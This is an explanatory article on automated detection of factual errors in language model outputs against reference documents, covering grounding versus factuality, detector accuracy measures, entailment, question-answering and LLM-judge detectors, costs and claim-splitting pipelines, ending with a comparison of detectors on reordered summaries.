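# Automated detection of factual errors in language model outputs against reference sources

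## What it means to check a text against a reference

Language models sometimes write false or invented statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to find them automatically is to compare the text with a trusted document, such as a medical guideline or the article being summarized. A program that does this is a detector, also called a verifier, metric, evaluator or autorater in papers. The detector checks whether the document supports each statement and flags the unsupported ones.

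Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example from British politics. In a BBC article, the MP Zac Goldsmith has just won an online primary with 70% of 9,227 votes. He had been the favourite for the Tory nomination for mayor of London, his main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and the sitting mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year. An early GPT model, tuned to write one-sentence summaries, turned this into the "bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election" of one "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". Three of the claims in that sentence, set beside the article, come out differently:

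| Claim in the summary | Matter in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is a Conservative | He was the favourite for the Tory nomination | supported |
| He wants to be Labour's candidate | Labour's Sadiq Khan is likely to be his main rival | contradicted |
| The election is in 2016 | No year for the election | unsupported |

The surname is wrong too, and it is less obvious which label that error deserves. The article mentions only a Goldsmith, but nothing in it rules out a Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues treated the name as something the article could not settle, which left their annotators to look for a Conservative MP called Goldwin on Wikipedia or Google. (There was none.)

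A claim is a checkable statement in a model's output, and an atomic claim carries a single piece of information, as each row of the table does. The reference document is the text that the check treats as true. It may come with the task, as the article does here, or the detector may have to search for it after the model has answered. A claim is supported if the reference states or implies it, contradicted if the reference states or implies the opposite, and unsupported if the reference does neither. The usual standard for "implies" is entailment, which is looser than logical proof and holds when a person who read the reference would conclude that the claim is most likely true.

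Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) used the same three labels under other names in *FEVER*. They altered sentences from Wikipedia to make 185,445 claims, and annotators marked each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Many later detectors use only two labels. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small detectors, merges contradicted and unsupported claims into one class because contradictions were rare in its test data. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of test sets, also merges them. As a result, the same flag covers both the error "Labour's candidate" and the correct but unsupported "2016".

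### Grounding and factuality

An output is grounded, or faithful, if it agrees with its reference document, whether or not the document is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world. The year 2016 is factual but not grounded. If the BBC had misprinted the 9,227 votes as 92,270, a summary that repeated the misprint would be grounded but wrong, and comparing it with the article could not reveal the error.

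In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the difference as two rules for judging a whole answer. Here, R is the reference and c is a claim in the answer.

- Under the grounding rule, the answer is hallucinated if it contains any c that R does not support.
- Under the factuality rule, the answer is hallucinated if it contains any c that R contradicts, or any specific c (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

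Both rules accept a correct answer with no added details. Both reject an answer that contradicts the reference or a correct answer with a false detail added. If a correct answer includes a true detail that isn't in the reference, only the grounding rule rejects it.

That disagreement can affect results more than anything else does. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small open models for factuality, using short references, and then had larger models label the same answers. With an instruction based on grounding, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, although the human labels marked only 153 as bad. An instruction based on factuality cut its wrong flags from 144 to 40, but it then missed 17 bad answers, having missed none before. The same change cut Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags only from 28 to 24, so the effect depends a good deal on which model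 is judging. Short references must also increase the effect, since a one-line reference leaves out nearly everything that is true about its subject.

In 2020, rejecting every claim that was missing from the source document would have excluded few true claims. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions that models made to their source articles were false. How strongly a claim's absence from the source suggests that it is false depends on the model that wrote the text, so a figure from one generation of models does not carry over to the next.

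Researchers have not agreed on whether a detector should target grounding or factuality. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing true additions where they make a better summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) presented a method in keeping with that view. Of the summarisers compared, it produced the fewest false names and other entities while keeping the highest share of true additions. Valjakka and colleagues accept grounding as a proper target for summaries and for answers built on retrieved documents, but object to tests that are meant to measure factuality and inadvertently measure grounding instead.

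A reference document can cause trouble by being outdated or different from a claim's source, as well as by being false. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against four European guidelines, using several search methods. The researchers reviewed all 606 flags by hand and found that 284 marked real errors, 235 were detector mistakes, and 87 resulted from the choice of reference. Of those 87 flagged claims, 50 differed from the guideline because they followed another source, and 37 matched a different version of it.

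A source can be real and relevant and still not support the claim it is cited for. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as a source of questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation details were all correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time. This mismatch can only be found by comparing the claim with the text of the cited paper.

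Other methods use no reference and instead look for warning signs in the model, such as uncertainty, disagreement between repeated answers, or patterns in its internal states. These methods cannot link an error to the passage it contradicts.

### Measuring a detector

From here on, contradicted claims count as unsupported, as they do for two-way detectors. The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported claims that the detector accepts. Precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so a low value of either lowers F1.

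Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are wrong. A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If a checker examines 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and flags 40 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones, its balanced accuracy is 85%. But only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct, so somebody who follows up every flag will find no error more than two-thirds of the time. Most of the flags are false alarms, even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because true claims far outnumber false ones.

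Plain accuracy is a worse guide. This detector gets 89.5% of the claims right, but one that never flagged anything would get 95%. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Hallucination to Truth*, that the common classification scores can mislead when one label is much rarer than the other.

Papers also differ on which class they call "positive". *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) treats hallucinated cases as positive, so its "recall" is the detection rate. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) treats supported claims as positive, so its "true negative rate" is the detection rate. The choice changes F1, which for the detector in the table is 43% if wrong claims are positive and 94% if correct claims are. Balanced accuracy is the same either way, which is one reason to prefer it.

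Balanced accuracy, however, doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, Godbole and Jia found two detectors with equal balanced accuracy but different error patterns. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the two figures were almost reversed for Bespoke-7B, a small specialised detector.

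The effect of rare errors follows from a short formula. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Error rates vary widely with the task. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test on well-documented topics, and measured about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on their own harder questions. At those rates, the formula shows that flags from the same detector in the table would be right 7% of the time on the easy topics and 77% of the time on the hard questions. As models make fewer mistakes, a smaller share of any given detector's flags are correct. *MiniCheck* makes low false alarms a requirement because most of the statements that models generate are correct.

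Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested models that look for invented citations in papers, most of them working from memory without a database. They took 2% as a realistic share of bad citations. At that rate, about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are right, the highest share of any independent checker, and it finds fewer than half of the bad citations. DeepSeek-V3.2 finds 91% of them but also flags 70% of the good ones, so fewer than one flag in 35 is right. The ranking by precision depends on the ratio of the detection rate d to the false-alarm rate f, so a high d does not help much if f rises too.

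A detector can still work well when errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,161 real peer reviews from a 2024 machine learning conference. Human annotators had found hallucinated statements about the submitted paper in only 20 of them. Qwen3-32B caught 19 of the 20 but wrongly flagged 337 other reviews, so about 5% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with 3 false alarms, so 85% of its flags were right. Their balanced accuracies differ much less, at 83% and 92%. Twenty bad reviews are too few to estimate the detection rates reliably, but the false alarms were counted over 1,141 clean reviews, and the gap between 337 and 3 is too large to be chance.

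### From summaries to chatbot answers

Detectors grew out of research on summarisation, where the standard score was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. A fluent summary can share many words and still be nonsense. Another model's summary of the London story said that "Nigel Goldsmith", leader of a different party, had already been elected mayor. Its ROUGE score for single words was 45.7, while the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested averaged 38.4. Over 500 articles, they found that ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, while a general-purpose entailment model reached 0.43. Between about 2020 and 2022, researchers built dedicated consistency checks based on entailment. One of them, FactCC, classified each sentence of a summary as entailed by the source or not, as *Abstractiveness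 Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) recounts. Language models then began to answer questions without a source document, and the meaning of "hallucination" broadened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces its shift from text without grounds in the input to text that is wrong about the world. By 2024, *MiniCheck* could treat summaries and chatbot answers as one problem, since both require checking a statement against a document, whether it was supplied at the start or retrieved later.

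Researchers have since compared detectors' labels with those of human annotators, deliberately altered texts and references to see whether the scores change, and used the scores to rank models and reward them in training. None of this requires anyone to read the flagged text. To learn whether people notice an error and what they do about it, researchers need experiments on readers, surveys, usage data and records of incidents in everyday use.

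## How a detector checks one claim against one document

To decide whether a document supports a claim, most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, often 0.5. They differ in how they compute the score.

An example from the training data of *MiniCheck* brings out the differences. In shortened form, the document has three sentences:

1. More than 5,000 members of a caravan have set up camp at the Tijuana Stadium.
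2. Renovations recently doubled the stadium's seating capacity.
3. Before the renovations, the stadium held 1,500 spectators.

The document supports the claim that the Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000, but a reader has to combine sentences 2 and 3 and double 1,500 to see this.

### Comparing sentences by entailment

An entailment model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It returns three probabilities that add up to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. To check a claim, the detector uses the document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

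Early attempts to do this with whole documents went badly, because the models had learned from pairs of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give a case where a model put the probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. Their remedy was to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For the same article, the entailment probabilities then look like this:

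| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler of the two SummaC detectors takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67 here. The bad sentence is easy to spot from its value of 0.04, but it lowers the average less in a longer summary. Nine good sentences at 0.98 and one bad one at 0.04 would still average 0.89. The highest value in a column can also be high by chance, so the second detector sorts all the column's values into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to turn that distribution into a score.

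This method fails on the stadium claim. Sentence 2 contains no number and sentence 3 contains a different one, so neither entails a capacity of 3,000, and the detector flags a correct claim. Laban and colleagues foresaw this problem for summaries that combine several sentences. They also tried splitting the document into blocks of two sentences, which worked about as well as single sentences. But their blocks don't overlap, so sentence 2 of the stadium document would be grouped with sentence 1 and separated from sentence 3, and the detector would flag the claim again. *MiniCheck* later ran SummaC on newer test data, comparing whole paragraphs instead, and found this faster and more accurate.

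### Asking both texts the same questions

Another early design turns the claim into questions and looks for answers that differ. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, do this in five steps:

1. Pick out the names and nouns in the summary as answers.
2. Have a language model write a question for each answer.
3. Discard any question that a second model cannot answer correctly from the summary itself.
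4. Have the second model answer the remaining questions from the document, or output "unanswerable".
5. Measure how many words each pair of answers shares, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match, and average the results.

One question might be "What is the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium?" The answer from the claim is 3,000. The second model extracts its answer from the document, where the only capacity figure it can find is 1,500. The two answers share no words, so the claim scores 0 on this question even though the document supports it.

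Counting shared words also causes errors. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" name the same body but score 0. Conversely, "1,500 spectators" and "3,000 spectators" contradict each other but score 0.5. The method does leave a question with two conflicting answers as a record that a person can read.

QuestEval also writes questions from the document to find what the summary leaves out, and combines the results from both sets of questions into one score. This helps in judging a summary's overall quality but makes the score less useful for finding errors, since a short summary loses points even if everything in it is true. When Scialom and colleagues dropped the questions written from the document, the score's correlation with human ratings of consistency rose from 0.42 to about 0.47.

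### Training a detector for the task

Researchers can train a model on examples of the errors it should find instead of borrowing one from another task. FactCC, the early classifier of summary sentences, was trained on about a million examples made by rules that swapped names or negated sentences. Such rules imitate the mistakes of older summarisers, but newer models make different ones. AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from several tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact verification.

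*MiniCheck* used far less data but built it with more care. Its synthetic set has 14,000 examples, and their purpose is to force the model to combine sentences. The first of two methods starts from a real claim on Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences but does not state the conclusion.
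4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out, so that one atomic claim loses its support.

The fourth step often fails, because the remaining text can still imply the claim. An automatic check threw out 53% of these documents for that reason. The stadium example came out of this process, and the original Wikipedia claim had two parts:

| Document | More than 5,000 people are staying at the stadium | The stadium holds 3,000 | Both parts together |
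|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| Number of people left out | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| Doubling of the capacity left out | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

The same claim can be correct according to one document and incorrect according to another, so a model cannot learn the labels from the claim alone or from how plausible it sounds.

Documents written by GPT-4 differ from real ones, so the second method starts from about 300 news articles. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from the article one at a time and use GPT-4 to determine which parts of the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary sentence with the other two thirds of its article, which sometimes happen to support it.

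The labels are far from perfect. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each method and agreed on the correct labels. The automatic labels matched theirs 80% and 78% of the time, while a single researcher working alone matched them 85% and 88% of the time. Training on the data still raised the best MiniCheck model's balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%. Asking GPT-4 for finished examples worked less well, and one model trained on such examples did worse than chance on claims that had to be checked against several sentences.

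MiniCheck also depends less on the threshold. Older detectors often needed a new threshold for each kind of text, and choosing one requires labelled examples that a user may not have. With one fixed threshold for all texts, the trained version of SummaC lost 9.2 points of balanced accuracy, while the best MiniCheck model lost 0.4.

### When the document is too long

Small detectors can read only a limited amount of text at once. MiniCheck's best model takes about 500 words of the document and AlignScore about 350. A longer document d has to go in as chunks d₁, d₂, … d_K, and the detector A scores the claim c against each of them. The usual rule keeps the highest score:

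A(d, c) = max over k of A(d_k, c)

The document supports the claim if at least one chunk does. Suppose the stadium article runs to 1,000 words, with the renovation near the top and the old capacity near the end. The first chunk says that the capacity doubled but gives no figure, so it might score 0.2. The second gives only the old capacity of 1,500 seats and might score 0.05. The maximum is 0.2, so the detector flags the claim, even though it might have scored 0.9 on the whole article. Training on multi-sentence claims cannot prevent this, because the model never receives the two sentences together. The same problem occurs when a claim draws on two documents, because MiniCheck also takes the maximum across documents.

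Godbole and Jia measured the effect with Bespoke-7B, a larger member of the MiniCheck family that can process long documents whole. They ran it once normally and once with 500-word chunks. They then looked for claims that shared more word pairs with the whole document than with any single chunk, since these might combine information from distant passages. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on such claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5% on every dataset.

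The maximum rule can also make a detector accept too many claims. If a detector wrongly accepts a false claim on 2% of chunks, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of accepting the claim on at least one chunk of a ten-chunk document. In Godbole and Jia's test, missed connections had a larger effect, and the chunked detector accepted about 6% fewer claims on average. Chunking could instead increase acceptances for very long documents, or for a detector that accepts claims easily.

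### Looking for contradictions as well as support

HallDetect, a 2026 design by Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cuts the document several times over. It keeps the whole text as one chunk, then divides it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. A small language model copies the claims out of the answer, and an entailment model compares each claim with every chunk. The score of a claim is

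score(c) = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction,

where the two probabilities may come from different chunks.

In the paper's worked example, which uses illustrative probabilities, a news report says that the mayor supports a light-rail extension, but a summary says that she opposed it. The highest probability of support for the summary's claim is 0.18 and the highest probability of contradiction is 0.86, so the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The summary also says that the new stations will have underground parking, which the report never mentions. That claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

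HallDetect judges the whole answer by the geometric mean of the claim scores and flags the answer if the mean is 0.5 or less. If any claim scores zero or below, HallDetect sets the mean to zero, so one confidently contradicted claim is enough to flag an otherwise perfect answer. The parking claim also triggers this rule, on a difference of only 0.15, even though the report does not contradict the claim and Oukelmoun and colleagues present the rule as one about contradictions.

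HallDetect includes the whole document as one of its chunks, so it can find support that ordinary chunking would miss. In the stadium example, however, another chunk may contain only the sentence about 1,500 spectators, which looks like a contradiction on its own. If the support is 0.90 and the contradiction 0.95, the score is −0.05, and HallDetect flags the whole answer because of a correct claim. HallDetect also cuts off any chunk that exceeds the entailment model's length limit, so the largest chunks of a long document may lose their ends.

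This trade-off may suit an auditor who worries more about missed errors than false alarms. On one set of news summaries, HallDetect caught at least 96% of the summaries with errors, but around four in ten of its flags were wrong. It is unclear whether contradiction probabilities are what helps. When Laban and colleagues added them to SummaC, its balanced accuracy changed by a point or less, rising with two entailment models and falling with the best one. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not separated the effect of their chunks from the effect of splitting the answer into claims. They also have not compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, and they name that comparison as the most important next experiment.

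### Prompting a language model as the judge

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the document, the text to check and an instruction that defines an error. Current models accept long documents, so the judge can receive all three stadium sentences at once, however far apart they are, and it can easily do the arithmetic.

The judge's instruction has to state rules that a trained detector learns from its examples. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints its instruction in full. The judge should flag an answer if at least one substantive claim contradicts the supplied text, or adds information that a reader could not reasonably infer from it, "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". It should not flag an answer for leaving something out, declining to answer, including harmless introductory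 phrases or paraphrasing the text fairly. The quoted clause makes this a check of grounding rather than factuality, though a judge may not be able to set aside what it already knows.

Prompts can also include solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. The prompts for the judges in *MiniCheck* had none, although GPT-4 was given four when it wrote the pairs of sentences for the training data. Some prompts tell the judge to reason step by step before it decides. This gives people an explanation to read, but it takes longer and costs more, since providers charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads. Liu and colleagues asked their generative judge, GPT-6 Sol, for only a verdict and a probability.

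### Judges that return only probabilities

Decision models, which several companies offered as judges in the autumn of 2026, answer questions without writing text. They take unstructured material and a set of questions with fixed answer options, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass (*Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, 2026). For the stadium, the material would be the document and the claim, and the output might be "supported 0.88, not supported 0.12". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) states that such a system should guarantee that neither the order of the options nor the presence of other questions affects the answer, and that the model can indicate when no option fits.

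Liu and colleagues compared five of these models with GPT-6 Sol. Their test of grounding used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every passage that the source text contradicts or does not support. The best decision model, Perplexity's pplx, matched GPT-6 Sol in balanced accuracy at less than 1% of the cost. The decision models fell behind when they had to find contradictions within a text or check whether an answer followed its instructions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar boundary in more general evaluation. The decision model Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text, but did worse when it had to work the verdict out, as in mathematics and code. The stadium claim is near this boundary because checking it takes one small calculation.

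The probabilities are useful mainly for deciding when to ask for a second opinion. Liu and colleagues' tests only partly supported the claim by Jev's developer that higher confidence means higher accuracy. Four of the five decision models were mildly overconfident, and 10% to 30% of their errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. GPT-6 Sol, which had to state its own probabilities, made 69% of its errors at that level. Low confidence is a better guide. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added irrelevant cues to the material, such as an appeal to authority, and 30% of the verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped in most of the tests, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

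Liu and colleagues used the three best decision models together in different ways:

- In a majority vote, all three judge every answer. On the grounding test this did worse than the best model alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.
- In arbitration, the third model judges only the answers on which the first two disagree. The verdicts are the same as in a vote, since a third voter cannot overturn two who agree, at roughly half the cost.
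- In a cascade, the best model decides first and passes on only the answers it is least sure about.

The cascade did best. On the grounding test, it beat GPT-6 Sol by 1.9 points of balanced accuracy and never used its third model. The researchers chose the share of answers to pass to the next model after seeing the results, which overstates the method's accuracy, but choosing it on separate data lowered the score by at most about half a point. A cascade can also end with a stronger judge. Li and colleagues sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to a reasoning model, and the results were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's cost.

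### Marking the wrong words

All of these designs can give a verdict on a sentence or a whole answer without showing where the error is. Other detectors mark the specific words that are wrong. Some use the document to classify each token (a word or piece of a word) as right or wrong, then join neighbouring wrong tokens into a passage. Others prompt a language model to copy out the words that the document does not support.

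If the stadium document lacked the sentence about the renovations, a good marker would highlight only "3,000" in the claim. In a similar case from RAGTruth, a news report gives the number of dead attackers as three and a model's summary gives it as four, so only one word is wrong. An invented detail, such as "the new stations will feature underground parking", is harder to mark because no single word is wrong and the marker has to highlight the whole statement.

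DAE, a detector from 2020, was an early step towards this. It checked each grammatical link in a sentence, such as the one between "capacity" and "3,000", and combined the results into one score. SummaC's simpler version and HallDetect help with the document instead, since both can identify the sentence in it that determined the result.

Isolated errors are easy to miss, which is one reason to check smaller pieces of text. In Liu and colleagues' test, pplx flagged 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol, a strong judge, caught 91% of the answers with one error, but it also raised many more false alarms.

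### What a check costs

A single check takes little compute, but fact-checking one answer can require many checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 atomic claims. Comparing every claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

The figures below come from dividing the total costs in two papers by the number of items checked. QAFactEval is a question-answering detector from 2022.

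| Detector | Design | Year of test | One check covers | Cost of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, best model | trained for the task | 2024 | a claim | $0.02 |
| AlignScore | trained for the task | 2024 | a claim | $0.02 |
| SummaC | entailment | 2024 | a claim | $0.07 |
| QAFactEval | question answering | 2024 | a claim | $0.14 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 2024 | a claim | $8.26 |
| pplx | decision model | 2026 | a whole answer | $0.03 |
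| Jev | decision model | 2026 | a whole answer | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | LLM judge | 2026 | a whole answer | $4.10 |

At these rates, checking one of those biographies would have cost more than a dollar with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck. The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable, because the documents differ in length and the 2024 costs of the small detectors assume a graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour, while the other costs are list prices for hosted models. Even so, these differences are too small to explain the gap between small detectors and generative judges. Using a decision model now costs about as much as running a small detector, and the provider hosts the model.

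A detector's speed depends largely on how many times it runs its models. Laban and colleagues timed several detectors on 503 news articles with one graphics card. An entailment model that took each article whole processed 6,200 documents a minute. SummaC, which compares every pair of sentences, processed about 435, and QuestEval, which writes and answers questions, processed fewer than 23. On the grounding test of 2026, the decision models took between 0.26 and 0.62 seconds per answer, and GPT-6 Sol took two seconds. HallDetect needs up to 31 comparisons for each claim, but Oukelmoun and colleagues report no running times.

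Checking all the sentences of a summary in one request can cost less than checking them separately, because the generative judge processes the document only once. For one set of dialogue summaries, this cut the cost of GPT-4 from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. The saving mostly disappears when each claim has its own documents, as when a detector searches for evidence after the model has answered.

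## How a long answer is split, checked and scored

A chatbot's answer often contains dozens of claims and comes with no reference document. Researchers therefore check it in stages. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search tool looks for evidence on each one, a detector compares each claim with the evidence, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. A mistake at any stage can distort the score, however good the detector is.

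### One answer, step by step

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, print a short biography of Mary I of England that a language model wrote. Lightly reworded, it has four sentences:

1. Mary I reigned over England and Ireland from July 1553 until she died.
2. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon.
3. After her father annulled the marriage, her status was in doubt and she lost her place in the line of succession.
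4. Her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeded their father in 1547, and she had to live with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate.

A typical pipeline would treat it roughly as follows:

1. A language model extracts the claims. Sentence 4 yields four: Edward VI was her half-brother, her half-brother succeeded their father in 1547, she was declared illegitimate, and she had to live with the humiliation. The whole biography yields about 14.
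2. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "Her half-brother succeeded their father in 1547" could be about any family, so it becomes "Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII in 1547".
3. The model drops what no source could settle, such as how humiliated Mary felt. That leaves 13 claims.
4. A search engine or a search through Wikipedia returns passages for each claim.
5. A detector decides whether the passages support the claim.
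6. A formula combines the verdicts. If all 13 claims are supported, the factual precision is 13/13, or 100%.

Yet the biography never explains how a woman who had lost her place in the succession became queen. Min and colleagues chose it as an example of an answer that has high precision but leaves out something important.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The pipeline took this shape between 2023 and 2024. Earlier checks often gave one verdict per sentence, but Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore checks each atomic claim separately. To test it, Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every claim against Wikipedia. The annotators found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search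 the web. Annotation cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

FActScore assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions closely enough. Other kinds of answer meet them less well because they contain advice, comparisons and opinions, which FActScore still extracts as claims. It leaves pronouns as they are, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits" without naming the person.

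SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted far too many claims. It split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", and extracted "3.2 is a number" from another answer. Trivial claims like these are easy to support, and overlapping claims mean the same fact is counted several times. The relevance check also removed some claims that were worth checking.

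VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Annotators who compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The number of claims VeriScore extracted also varied sensibly with the kind of text, from about two per sentence in biographies to almost none in short stories.

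| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | all | all that pass a relevance check | verifiable ones only |
| Vague references | left in place | rewritten in a separate step | resolved during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Song and colleagues spent $1,038 using prompted models to check 400 answers by GPT-4o. They then trained small open models to do the work, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics card. *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced a faster metric based on VeriScore, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the original, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

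### What gets lost in the splitting

A claim can change meaning when a model extracts it from its sentence. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer which said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price but left out the condition, so it checked a forecast that the answer had not made.

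Four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user questions and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous reference. The annotators also found an average of 1.24 relations between statements per answer, such as cause or sequence, that SAFE had not extracted, compared with an average of 24.5 claims that it had.

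VeriFact adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing relations, and VeriFact rewrites anything that at least one model flags. A single model agreed poorly with the annotators, but the three together found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations. False alarms do little harm at this stage, since a complete claim usually stays intact when rewritten.

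On a set of answers chosen because SAFE handled them badly, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 41.7% for the best earlier method. VeriFact's rate may be too low, because GPT-4o counted the incomplete claims and was also one of the three models that had looked for claims to repair. But the rate rose only to 26.3% when VeriFact ran without GPT-4o.

A pipeline that leaves claims incomplete will tend to overestimate a model's accuracy. When annotators completed such claims by hand, the labels of a quarter of them changed. Fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted.

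Longer claims avoid some of this damage but are harder to check. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Searching for the victory and the reputation separately can confirm both without confirming that one strengthened the other. But if the claim is left whole, a detector may find no single passage that covers it.

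### True claims in a misleading order

The biography of Mary says that she lost her place in the succession after her father annulled his marriage. Splitting that sentence into one claim about the annulment and another about the succession removes the word "after", so a version with the two events reversed would produce the same claims and the same perfect score.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie around this weakness. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a text describes the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

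The test has 1,303 source texts, either transcripts of television series or passages from books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. Human checkers found that at least 98% of the sampled rewrites kept the events themselves intact.

The researchers then measured how often a detector gives a correct summary a higher score than a misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

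| Detector | What it compares with the source | Correct summary scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | atomic claims | 50.5% |
| SummaC, better version | sentences | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | the whole summary | 64.2% |
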